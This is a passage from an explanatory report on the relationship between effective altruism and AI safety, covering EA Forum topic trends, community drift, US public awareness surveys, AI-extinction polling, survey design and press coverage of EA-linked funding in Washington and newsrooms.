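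Who attends conferences also shapes how people see the movement. A global health worker considering EA Global in Boston asked the organisers whether it would be worth the trip. They estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health and said they aimed to give it about 15% of the content. Global health would still look marginal to anyone at the venue, even with a larger share of the programme than of the attendees.

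### The forum

*EA EDA*, an analysis of the EA Forum in 2023, found that AI safety was the most common topic by number of posts. It ranked third by comments and by karma, the forum's voting score, behind two topics about the movement itself. Most posts have several topic labels, so these rankings can't be converted into shares of forum activity.

The share of forum posts about global health and development slowly increased between September 2014 and June 2023, according to a longer analysis by a forum user. This doesn't fit the popular story that AI drove out global health. Posts about AI safety increased rapidly only from about autumn 2021, several years after AI had become a priority for 80,000 Hours and the movement's largest funder. The forum grew overall, and AI was its fastest-growing topic.

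Newer evidence is patchier. One newcomer who visited the forum after an introductory workshop was surprised to count at least 6 AI threads among the 11 on the front page. Brooks and colleagues collected all the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, and used AI models to summarise the mood of each month. AI featured heavily, but so did cuts to American health aid and the welfare of very small animals. In July 2025, "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk". The project didn't publish a breakdown by cause, and figures for each cause's current share seem to be unavailable.

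The EA Forum's front page is a poor measure of the movement's work and probably overstates AI, because posts reflect what members like to argue about. Anybody can have an opinion on whether AGI will arrive by 2030, which is still an open question, but there is less left to say about whether bed nets work. A cause can therefore receive a lot of money and produce very few threads. Members' anxiety about the movement's identity also adds to the number of posts about AI. *Events on the EA Forum* lists an "EA and AI Debate Week" for 2026, for example.

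### How the impression can feed itself

Barnes (2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, asked how closely the two should be tied. In reply, one commenter described how AI safety could come to dominate the movement without anyone intending it.

1. People who work on AI, or have just been won over to it, post about it a lot. A visitor sees the forum and concludes that this is what the movement is now about.
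2. Members who care about other causes start to feel that they don't belong, and take part less.
3. Funders offer money for AI work. Somebody who is struggling to find a job switches to AI out of necessity, without being convinced by the arguments.
4. Leaders treat a move into AI as a success and other career changes as neutral, so the people who run local groups concentrate on recruits likely to make that move.
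5. AI's share of the remaining members rises, and the next visitor sees an even stronger signal.

Another commenter had heard something like the second step at conferences, where global health people had told them "we're not sure this place is really for us anymore". Such people can leave easily because global health has plenty of conferences, employers and funders outside the movement. AI safety largely grew up inside effective altruism, so in 2023 people working on it had fewer other places to go.

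Robinson worries about a similar loop among leaders. The Centre pays some attention to surveys of people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for those who run the movement's organisations. If respondents favour work on existential risk, the Centre might invite more people who do that work next time, and the next survey would then show stronger support for it.

Each step is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of AI's growth within the movement the loop explains. The same commenter who reported the conference remarks suggested checking whether global health people now attend fewer EA Global events, have worse experiences there or are less likely to come back. Those figures would test the explanation in a way that overall attendance can't, because a conference can grow while one group leaves it. EA Global London 2025 was the largest in the series. *A reflection on EA Global London*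 reports that the 523 people who answered its survey gave it a record score of 9.07 out of 10 for likelihood of recommending it, but the survey didn't reach people who had already stopped coming.

Persuasion explains some of the growth. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed their top cause since joining. Robinson once saw AI safety as a delusion of privileged technology workers, but came to take it seriously after many hours of talking with effective altruists who shared his values. If AI were only driving out people who favoured other causes, animal advocates should have been leaving too, but animal welfare's rating has risen alongside AI's, and highly engaged members favour animal welfare more than others do.

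Some people miss these signals. In the discussion of Barnes's post, one member described meeting somebody at EA Global London 2023 who had finished an AI safety fellowship but hadn't known the conference covered AI safety until someone suggested going.

### Reardon's retreat

The best-known description of the change from inside is *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, a 2025 essay by Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours. Reardon wrote that a retreat for about 25 people prompted the essay. The host was a former local effective altruism group that had taken a neutral name but kept roughly the same causes. Reardon guessed that three or four attendees were vegetarian or vegan, where he would once have expected about 70%. A short talk on earning to give drew polite nods and basic questions that a general audience might ask, and a few people seemed mildly offended. Almost everything else on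 the programme was about technical AI safety or AI policy.

Reardon wrote that the story was "fictionalized", so its numbers aren't measurements. Even if every detail were exact, they would describe one retreat by a group that had already dropped the movement's name. The essay is still useful testimony, because Reardon had spent years advising newcomers and thought that they had changed. He was alarmed that the guests cared about AI but showed little interest in the moral questions that had led earlier members to the movement. On his account, people interested in AI, who perhaps weren't effective altruists at all, had replaced the effective altruists, who hadn't all turned to AI themselves.

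He saw the new strategy at 80,000 Hours as the clearest example of the trend, because the organisation seemed to be announcing that the search for the best cause was over. Koehler, who works there, answered that people and organisations have always needed intermediate goals in order to do good. A bed-net charity has one too, and nobody accuses it of ending that search. But unlike a bed-net charity, 80,000 Hours used to devote a large part of its work to helping people compare causes.

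In a 2026 sequel, Reardon blamed the timing of the FTX collapse. The movement was already becoming more professional, and many of its leading figures already agreed that AI mattered most. Some were trying out a respectable AI safety "field" in which nobody had to take a pledge or give up meat, which he considered a worthwhile experiment. Then FTX failed, the movement's name became an embarrassment, and the experiment became "the only lifeboat in a storm". When he wrote the sequel, Reardon was recruiting a co-founder to help rebuild in-person groups where people work through the arguments for themselves, so he had a reason to describe the decline vividly.

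A commenter on the sequel who doesn't work on AI said that people like them got less out of the movement in 2026 than in 2022, both professionally and socially. They said that conferences meant long conversations with people who could rarely help, and that funding for anything other than AI had "dried up". Another reader replied that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to the $100 million it already planned to give through GiveWell in 2026, and that the donor network Founders Pledge had gone from moving $25 million in 2022 to $140 million in 2024. The first commenter accepted the point about total funding but stood by the rest of the complaint, saying that five years earlier there had been more fellowships, grants and awards than they could possibly apply for, and that this was no longer true. Most of the new health money goes to charities that deliver nets, medicines and vaccines,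 so it could double without creating any openings for a researcher like this commenter.

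## Find out what the public knows: the surveys and their limits

Most Americans have no opinion about how effective altruism relates to AI because they have never heard of effective altruism. In surveys that check people's answers, only 1–2% of adults know the term. Some polls have put the figure above 20%, but they didn't check whether people who claimed to know the term really did.

### Measuring awareness of an obscure term

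People often claim to have heard of things they haven't, usually without meaning to deceive anyone. They see "effective altruism" on a list, recognise both words and tick the box because the phrase sounds familiar. Rethink Priorities, which also surveys the movement's members, therefore uses several stages to check the claim in Pulse, its series of surveys of American adults.

1. Respondents tick the terms they have heard of on a list. Most of the terms have nothing to do with effective altruism, so the list gives little hint of what the researchers are after. One of them, "globally neutral advocacy", is an invention.
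2. Anyone who ticks "effective altruism" and claims at least a basic understanding of it has to explain it in their own words.
3. Researchers code the explanations. An answer meets the stringent standard if it clearly refers to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to a person or scandal connected with the movement. The permissive standard also lets in vaguer answers that point in the right direction. Copied definitions don't count.

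In the 2025 round, 12% of respondents ticked effective altruism and 8% ticked "globally neutral advocacy", an invented term. The difference of 4 points doesn't measure how many people really know effective altruism, because some phrases attract more false claims than others. The same subtraction would put awareness of "longtermism", a real word that 5% ticked, at minus 3%. The invented term shows that overclaiming is common, but respondents' explanations are needed to show how many really knew effective altruism, which was between one in twelve and one in six of those who ticked it.

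Asking people to explain effective altruism can also give misleading results. In the group's 2022 survey, many people worked out a fair definition from the two words and said they were guessing. Others seem to have looked it up. The survey's list of terms included "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term that only 2.8% of the whole sample ticked. Among people whose explanation of effective altruism met the stringent standard, 10.4% ticked it, which is hard to believe even of well-read people. Leaving out those who did would have lowered the awareness estimates by about a tenth. Some people who had once heard of the movement will have forgotten what it was and failed the test, but the researchers thought their figures were too high on balance.

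### Results from 2022 to 2025

The group has published three large surveys using this general approach, each weighted to match the US adult population.

| Fieldwork | Respondents | Claimed awareness | Permissive | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% or less |

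The apparent fall since 2022 may be due more to changes in method than to people forgetting. The 2022 figures probably include respondents who had looked up a definition, while the later rounds screened out copied definitions. The surveys do seem to rule out a large rise, even though FTX collapsed after the first one and its founder was in the news for months.

One reader of the 2022 results thought that even 2.6% was far too high an estimate of the share of Americans who had heard of effective altruism, and guessed 0.1%. The researchers replied that 0.1% would mean only about 50 Americans had heard of the movement for every moderately engaged effective altruist. They expected far more than 50, because most people who hear of a movement never join it.

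The movement's organisations are no better known. In 2025, few adults claimed to have heard of GiveWell (6%), Open Philanthropy (4%) or 80,000 Hours (about 1%), whose change of direction that spring caused much argument among members. *Pulse 2024* reports that about as many people claimed to have heard of Will MacAskill and Nick Bostrom as of "Jim Spacer", a man the researchers had made up. By contrast, more adults in 2025 claimed to have heard of Sam Bankman-Fried (20%) and FTX (16%) than of effective altruism. Nobody checked these claims, so the true figures are lower. The Humane League, an animal charity, had surprisingly high recognition in 2024, probably because Americans were thinking of their local Humane Society.

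Awareness rises with education and income, and in 2025 men were two to three times as likely as women to know the term. It is also much higher at elite universities. In 2022, 4.1% of students at the top 50 American universities met the stringent standard and 7.9% the permissive one. A separate survey at New York University, with somewhat looser coding, found 7.4% and 10.6%. *Pulse 2024* mentions other work suggesting an average above 10% at elite universities. An organiser at one of these universities will therefore meet informed people, and perhaps informed critics, far more often than a national poll would suggest.

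There seem to be no comparable published surveys of journalists or legislative staff, or of the public outside the United States. But the American results led one Dutch group to commission its own research.

The newest data are also getting old. AFP reported that in autumn 2026 the movement, once little known outside technology and policy circles, was drawing attention because of warnings about AI and criticism from the Trump administration. No poll published since then seems to have measured public awareness of the movement. Awareness has probably risen, but the experience of FTX is a reason not to assume it has risen much.

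### Why a poll could report 22%

YouGov, a polling company, once found that 16% of Americans said they were familiar with effective altruism. In 2023 it reported 22% from a sample of 1,000, which would be nearly 60 million adults if the sample was representative. In the tables for YouGov's *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth*, 28% answered yes, 52% answered no and 20% were not sure.

The question in those tables is "Are you familiar with effective altruism?" Respondents didn't have to explain the term, so someone who misremembered it or didn't want to look ignorant could easily say yes. In October 2023 Rethink Priorities ran its own survey to see whether awareness had jumped after the FTX scandal. About 16% claimed to have heard of the term, 3% seemed to understand it and roughly 1% met the stringent standard. The 22% is therefore a reasonable measure of how many people will say they are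 familiar with effective altruism, but not of how many know what it is.

In the same poll, 81% of those who said they were familiar with effective altruism approved of it. This figure has the same weakness, since most of these people were probably approving of the words. In the tables with the 28% figure, the next question asks whether people approve of effective altruism, which it defines as using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Few people would object to that definition, and it doesn't mention AI.

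Anyone quoting an awareness figure should first check whether respondents had to show that they knew the term. If they didn't, it is accurate to say only that they "say they have heard of it".

### What people think of it

Most people who know of effective altruism like it. In 2025, 65–70% of respondents who knew of it were positive and 20–28% were negative, depending on the standard for counting someone as aware. In 2024, the figures were 70% and 22% by the permissive standard, but 51% and 38% by the stringent one.

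The coding explains the 2024 gap better than one reader's suggestion that people like the movement less the more they know about it. Any answer that mentions FTX meets the stringent standard, because someone who knows about that link has clearly come across the movement, however little else they know. Only 39 people met that standard in 2024, and the nine who alluded to FTX were all negative. If 38% of the 39 were negative, or about 15 people, those nine make up more than half of them. Without the nine, roughly 20 of the remaining 30 would be positive and 6 negative, which is close to the permissive result. These counts are rough because the published percentages are weighted, but they show how few people can swing the figures.

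Awareness of FTX was also linked to lower ratings of effective altruism in 2025. Among people who met the stringent standard, the average rating was 4.4 for those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 for those who hadn't. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't prove that FTX lowered anybody's opinion. People who have heard of FTX may differ in other ways, such as following business news or distrusting rich donors generally. The comparison also doesn't show that the fraud damaged AI safety or malaria charities, because it covers only ratings of effective altruism.

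The researchers also described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it. In 2024, 64% of them responded positively and 9% negatively. In 2025, 57% were positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative. Positive ratings fell most among Republicans, older people and those with less education, but 50% of Republicans were still positive and only 10% negative. Critics had little hostility to draw on, at least in spring 2025.

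### What nobody has measured

None of these surveys shows how many people equate effective altruism with AI risk, because none of them asked.

High awareness wouldn't show whether people can tell effective altruism from concern about AI catastrophe, either. The coders were checking whether respondents had come across the movement, so a specific but wrong answer could meet the stringent standard. Somebody who wrote that effective altruists are the people who think AI will kill us all might well count as aware, despite clearly conflating the two.

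People who hadn't heard of effective altruism can't show us whether the public already links it to AI, because the survey told them about the link. The description they read named three kinds of problem that the movement mostly wants charities to tackle: global poverty, factory farming and long-term dangers, with AI as the example. Asking them afterwards whether the movement has anything to do with AI would only test their memory. Their answers do show that a brief mention of AI among other causes doesn't put most people off. An experiment comparing two versions of the description would be needed to find out whether they would have preferred one without AI.

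The easiest way to learn more would be to reread the old answers. The published results include a count of the explanations that alluded to FTX, but not of those that mentioned AI. The 2022 survey alone should contain several hundred explanations that met the permissive standard, written before FTX failed and before ChatGPT came out. Many are guesses, but counting those that mention AI would still give a baseline for comparing later rounds.

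Even a well-run national survey would not reveal the views of a small group whose opinion matters a great deal to an organisation. In a discussion of how few people have heard of effective altruism, one participant objected that friendly organisations, particularly in the United States, had refused to be publicly associated with the participant's own organisation because of its effective altruist branding. Three or four such refusals could seriously harm an organisation without affecting the results of a poll of 5,600 people.

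### Fear of AI is far more common

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll, run with The Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% of adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). Among Democrats, 40% saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans.

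Other polls from 2026 give different numbers, mostly because they ask different questions.

- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.
- Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers a September survey for Politico in which 17% of adults thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.
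- International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) has the highest figure, and "could threaten" is also the easiest of these statements to accept.

Even the 27% is more than ten times the share of adults who could show any knowledge of effective altruism. If 2% of adults knew the term and all of them saw a high risk of extinction, which is certainly an exaggeration, they would account for 2 of the 33 percentage points in the October poll. The other 31 points, or about 94% of those who see a high risk, would be people who couldn't say what effective altruism is. Even if all of the 12% who claim to know the term really did, they could account for only about a third of those who see a high risk.

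The awareness figures are a year and a half older than the October poll, but awareness would have had to rise about eightfold for even half of the people who see a high risk to know of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, the full report on the 2024 round, also includes one comparison without a time gap, because the same sample answered questions about both subjects. About 1% knew of effective altruism. Of three views of AI development, respondents agreed most with the view that AI could seriously endanger humanity and needs research, oversight, regulation or even a pause.

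Almost nobody who fears AI is therefore an effective altruist. A legislator who gets a letter about human extinction from AI should assume the writer has never heard of the movement, unless the letter suggests otherwise.

It is less clear where the fear does come from. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes how participants responded to different arguments for regulation. In the second round, they heard about a real incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and started mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The researchers hadn't expected to need a real example, but it made catastrophe much more plausible to participants. This suggests that people draw their idea of an AI catastrophe from films and find it more believable when they hear related news. The evidence is weak, though, because the script had acknowledged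 that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

The polls also can't show that effective altruism had no influence on the public, because people can pick up an idea without knowing who paid to develop or spread it. A researcher who warns about AI on the evening news, for example, may have trained on a fellowship funded by effective altruist donors without viewers knowing it. The September poll ran while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were making headlines, and several of Anthropic's founders and early investors have ties to the movement. So the movement may have done a good deal to spread the fear, even though hardly any of the people who feel it know the movement's name. To find out how much, researchers would have to ask people where they first heard the idea and then trace those sources back.

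Many people who see this risk don't worry about it much day to day. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. In the 2024 Pulse survey, 60% said they worried fairly little about AI day to day. Calling extinction likely in a survey takes far less commitment than giving up a career to prevent it, which is another reason not to treat the people who do each as one group.

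### How many people a survey would need

A pollster who wanted to ask aware people about AI would soon run out of them. If 1% of 5,600 respondents know the term, that is 56 people. The usual margin of error at 95% confidence is widest when opinion is evenly split:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 56) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percentage points.

If 40% of those 56 people said that effective altruism is mainly about AI, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 53%. It would then be unclear whether most of the group they represent made this mistake.

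Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 385 people who know the term, because 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384. If 1% of adults know it, a pollster would have to contact about 38,500 adults to find that many. The number falls quickly in groups where more people know the term.

| Whom to survey | Share who know the term | People needed to find 385 |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, stringent standard | 1% | 38,500 |
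| US adults, permissive standard | 2% | 19,250 |
| Students at elite US universities | 10% | 3,850 |

These numbers are minimums, because weighting a sample to match the population makes it less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, but the actual margin was 3.5 because weighting multiplied the variance by 1.68. With the same increase in variance, the 56 people would give a margin of 17 points, and a 5-point margin would require nearly 65,000 respondents.

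Most of those people would only have to answer the screening questions, which makes the survey more practical. A pollster could add these questions to existing surveys and send the full questionnaire to the few who pass. A student survey would be much cheaper, but its results would apply only to students. A charity that worries about what journalists think should survey journalists, even if it can reach only a hundred.

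### Questions that would measure the three errors

The survey should begin with the list of terms and the request for an explanation. It should not mention AI until respondents have answered the first question below, because an earlier mention would suggest the association the survey is meant to measure.

**Taking the movement for the cause.** These two questions are for people who have shown that they know the term.

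1. "What do people involved in effective altruism mainly work on? Name up to three things." The figure to report is the share who name AI and nothing else.
2. "Think of every $100 that effective altruist donors gave last year. How much do you think went to each of these?" The options would be global health and poverty, farmed animals, AI, pandemics and other disasters, climate, and anything else. Moore's estimates for 2025 give a rough answer key, with about $50 for global health and $30 for all catastrophic risks together. AI's share is rising fast, so a guess of $40 or $50 shouldn't count as a mistake. A guess of $80 or more should.

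**Taking the cause for the movement.** This question is for the same people.

3. "Out of every 100 Americans who think AI could cause human extinction, how many would you guess are involved in effective altruism?" The true answer is well below one, since the movement counts its followers in the tens of thousands and tens of millions of Americans see a high risk. People tend to overestimate the size of any small group, so the survey should ask the same thing about another one, such as Quakers. Only the amount by which guesses for effective altruists exceed guesses for Quakers would be evidence of conflation.

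**Carrying reputation across.** Anyone can answer these questions, because the survey supplies the facts.

4. Everybody reads a short, accurate account of the FTX fraud. A random half also read that Bankman-Fried was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that funds both AI safety research and malaria charities. Everybody then says whether they would support a law requiring safety tests for AI models, and whether they would give to a charity that hands out bed nets. If the half who read about the donations are less favourable to either, the fraud's reputation has carried across. With 800 people in each half, the survey would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference.
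5. To test the opposite direction, everybody in a fresh sample reads a warning that AI could end humanity and a description of the bed-net charity. A random half also learn that effective altruists promote both. Everybody then says whether they would give to the charity.
6. After each rating: "What was the main reason for your answer?" Some people may bring up FTX or effective altruism without having read about the link, and they are the best evidence of what the public already believes. The comparisons between halves show only what people would do if somebody told them.

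Questions 1 to 3 need a "don't know" option, and researchers should report those answers separately. Someone who has heard of effective altruism but doesn't know what it funds isn't confusing it with anything. Respondents should also see the correct figures at the end, since a survey that reaches tens of thousands of people could otherwise spread the mistake it is meant to measure.

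## Read press coverage for the link: what reporting says and how to classify it

Journalists have linked effective altruism to fear of AI since at least 2022, and the best-known stories rest on real grants, jobs and forum posts. Most of these stories are weaker when they infer what people believed or did from who funded them. Readers who notice that inference can still learn from a hostile article.

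### Before the Washington stories

In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Salon's *Selling longtermism* warned that effective altruists cared a great deal about marketing and "brand-management", and advised caution about how they presented their views.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, turned the criticism towards AI that November. In her Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, she pointed to the AI careers that 80,000 Hours recommended and to the billionaires who funded AI safety work, including Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz. Those facts were on the public record. Her inference that this money had shaped the whole field of AI in ways that hurt marginalised people is much harder to establish, because Google and Microsoft had commercial reasons to build powerful systems anyway. The essay was an opinion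 piece and included no replies from the donors.

In 2023 the Washington Post reported on students at Stanford and other elite universities who had taken up the cause of preventing an AI catastrophe. *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a summary on the EA Forum, quotes the article's subtitle, in which a "billionaire-backed movement" recruits students "to fight killer AI". The article covered funding for student groups and fellowships, and whether the danger was plausible.

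### Politico on the advisers in Washington

Politico's reporter Brendan Bordelon began a series on these networks in late 2023, according to *Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*. The October story, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, contains many details that readers can check. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. The three senators leading the Senate's work on AI law each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given the RAND Corporation, a think tank, $15.5 million in two months.

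The story's critics drew a longer chain from these facts:

1. Open Philanthropy pays for a fellow.
2. The fellow promotes Open Philanthropy's view of AI.
3. A senator's office adopts that view and writes a law, such as a licensing scheme for advanced AI.
4. The law protects OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with ties to Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz, from smaller competitors.

Politico documented the first step. It had some evidence for the second, including a 2022 document that invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. But the same document said that "ideological diversity" was valued and that candidates weren't expected to hold any particular worldview. For the last two steps, Politico mostly reported critics' predictions.

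The people named replied at length. Horizon's director said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and several Senate offices said that senators or senior staff directed the work. But Politico rightly reported that Horizon's director did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

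Other outlets soon retold the story in stronger words. Some critics in Politico's story had suspected concealment, but Lazzaro (2023) stated as fact in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", though much of the evidence had come from Horizon's and Open Philanthropy's own websites. The Daily Caller News Foundation called Open Philanthropy "left-wing".

Politico's follow-up around the turn of the year, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, focused more on the people. An anonymous researcher called the arrival of effective altruists "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a cult and said members tended to go by three initials, like SBF. Politico also reported that nearly all effective altruists believe AI poses an existential threat, but cited no survey.

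Connell made one testable claim, that superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre answered that its work on large biological threats long predated its first such grant, in 2016. Both accounts could be true, since a centre can work on pandemics for years and still adjust its language to please a new donor. Comparing its research proposals from before and after 2016 would help settle the matter.

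One reader on the EA Forum complained in *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* that such articles give the movement's work a sentence or two and spend the rest on conflict. That criticism is fair for an article about the whole movement, but a story about who pays congressional staff doesn't need several paragraphs on the movement's other work, such as providing bed nets.

### OpenAI's board

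On 17 November 2023, between Politico's two reports, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had well-documented ties to effective altruism. Many commentators inferred that fear of AI had driven the decision. Ped30's *WSJ* (2023), a blog post pointing to the Wall Street Journal's coverage, counted "two strikes" against the movement within a week.

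Toner replied publicly that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI down, and that the issue was their ability to supervise the company. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the findings of a review by an outside law firm, WilmerHale, which attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's new board oversaw the review and had a stake in its outcome, but the finding matched what Toner, who was on the losing side, had said about the pace of development. The directors' ties to effective altruism were real and worth reporting, but they are poor evidence of why the board acted.

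### Did the movement hide its interest in AI?

In a Techdirt article, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses effective altruism of a "bait-and-switch", using poverty relief to attract people and then steering them towards AI. She draws on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes a "public-facing EA" concerned with global poverty from a "core EA" concerned with existential risk.

The posts by MacAskill and Yudkowsky are signs that the public message didn't match what many leading members cared about most. Weiss-Blatt also cites similar evidence from other people inside or close to the movement.

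- Scott Alexander, a rationalist blogger who supported AI safety charities, wrote in 2015 that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces."
- Jonas Vollmer said in 2018 that his fundraising organisation prioritised the long-term future, but that it was much easier to raise money for poverty charities.
- Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, found at a conference in Oxford that the core people mostly put the far future first, while introductory materials mentioned it in less prominent places. Kulveit was happy with the priority but uneasy about the mismatch.
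- Sam Hilton, who had organised local effective altruists, wrote in 2020 of feeling that a career coach at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push AI.

Weiss-Blatt's further claim that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members is harder to support. Alexander and Yudkowsky were influential but did not found the Oxford organisations. MacAskill did, and he wrote in June 2012 that newcomers often start with poverty or animals and are then convinced by the arguments about existential risk. Someone with a secret plan could have written that, but so could someone describing how friends had changed their minds. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described a "funnel" that takes people from its audience to its core, but political parties and churches also try to turn sympathisers into committed members.

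A 2019 guide for people introducing others to effective altruism warned that newcomers might feel misled if they heard only about poverty and then found an event full of speculative research. It advised mentioning a wide range of causes from the start.

The bait-and-switch accusation fits some recruits better than it fits donors who followed GiveWell's recommendations. Those donors got what they paid for, because GiveWell's grants go to global health. The recruits gave their time, and sometimes their careers, without a clear picture of what the leaders wanted. Private correspondence from the founding years could show whether the founders intended a bait-and-switch. Weiss-Blatt relies on old posts and doesn't include new replies from the people who wrote them.

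### The Washington Examiner and the newsroom fellowships

The Horizon fellows were in the news again in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The reporter, Robert Schmad, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had given Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Two of Horizon's own profiles described fellows working on export controls for advanced computer chips, a policy many effective altruists support.

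Schmad then reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying such chips. Readers may infer from the order of events that the fellow shaped the bill, but Banks's office didn't respond when asked about this. Schmad noted that national security hawks also favour export controls, so Banks, a Republican critical of China, probably didn't need an effective altruist to suggest the idea. Horizon replied that host offices direct the fellows' work. A source close to the institute added that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism.

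The article also repeats an ethics campaigner's remark about a "conflict of interest" without giving its date. Politico had published the same remark, word for word, two years earlier, so treating the two stories as independent evidence would count one interview twice.

Eight days later, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism was paying reporters' salaries at Bloomberg, Time, NBC News and elsewhere. Tarbell's donors included Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI had complained about an NBC article from that October. Tarbell replied that attempts to discredit its journalists proved why its funding mattered. This dispute doesn't show whether the funding affects coverage, but comparing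 the fellows' stories with their colleagues' would be a first step in finding out.

The accusation had grown by May 2026, when the New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026) described 80 "embedded" journalists. It named three programmes that pay reporters, but by the Post's own account, George Soros largely funds one and another belongs to the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Post gave no breakdown, so readers can't tell how many of the 80 had received money from effective altruist donors. It also treated the columnist Ezra Klein's recommendation of GiveWell as promotion of a cult. The Post did quote the statement on Tarbell's website that donors have no editorial control. Klein, Anthropic and the journalism programmes did not respond to the Post's questions.

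In *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, a defender of the movement objected that the Post never justified the word "cult-like", but conceded that the figure of 80 depends a bit on how one counts.

That same month, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced Humans First, a campaign against Big Tech's development of dangerous AI, to a project of the Center for AI Safety with early money from Open Philanthropy. People deciding whether to join such a campaign would reasonably want to know about its origins and funding, but these don't show that the people who join are effective altruists.

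### Nobody has counted the coverage

Nobody seems to have published a content analysis of how the press covers effective altruism. Weiss-Blatt complained in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that there was too little in-depth reporting on the movement's role, while many effective altruists feel that reporters mention little else. Without a count, nobody can say whether the link has become more common in press coverage. The stories above can't show a trend, because they are the ones people argued about. When the Humans First story appeared, the Washington Examiner's page for articles tagged "effective altruism" listed only three.

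Researchers have studied coverage of AI's dangers more systematically. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) uses an AI model to classify 16,312 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that reported harms from AI, from outlets in 27 countries. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of them, while about half covered social harms such as job losses and political deception. The share mentioning existential risk was 9.1% in right-biased outlets and 6.8% in left-biased ones. The model put 14.6% of 1,060 checked summaries into a plainly wrong category, so such a small gap may not mean much.

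In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 12,385 articles from six countries, taken from the same news database and period. They placed 20% of the American articles in the category "AI system safety, failures, & limitations". This is consistent with the 7% figure because the category includes chatbots that make mistakes as well as machines that wipe out humanity. Within it, left-biased outlets wrote more about unreliable systems and right-biased outlets wrote more about extinction.

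Both studies cover only free articles in English, and neither recorded mentions of effective altruism. They also end well before the warnings of 2026. *Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasised current effects of AI over speculative futures. At least in these samples, extinction has been a small part of AI coverage, and stories about who funds concern about it are probably an even smaller part.

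### Five questions for classifying an article

A communications officer or researcher can classify an article by answering these questions:

1. **Does it define effective altruism?** Record "broadly" if the definition would cover someone who gives only to malaria charities, "only through AI" if it wouldn't, or "no".
2. **Does it name a cause other than AI?** Note whether the article presents that cause as current work or as something the movement used to do.
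3. **What kind of link does it assert?** Choose from ideas, money, organisations and people, and record the one on which the main point depends. Add "identity" if the article treats the movement and the cause as the same thing.
4. **What evidence does it give?** Write down the article's most serious claim first, then look for a document, a figure or a named witness that supports that claim. A well-documented grant doesn't count as evidence of influence.
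5. **Does it call anyone an effective altruist who rejects the label?** This requires a search for the person's own statements, with dates, because people change their minds.

The table applies these questions to a Politico report, an investigation by the conservative Washington Examiner and Texas Public Radio's explainer *The AI safety debate is confusing*. The explainer appeared in September 2026, after officials began attacking the movement by name.

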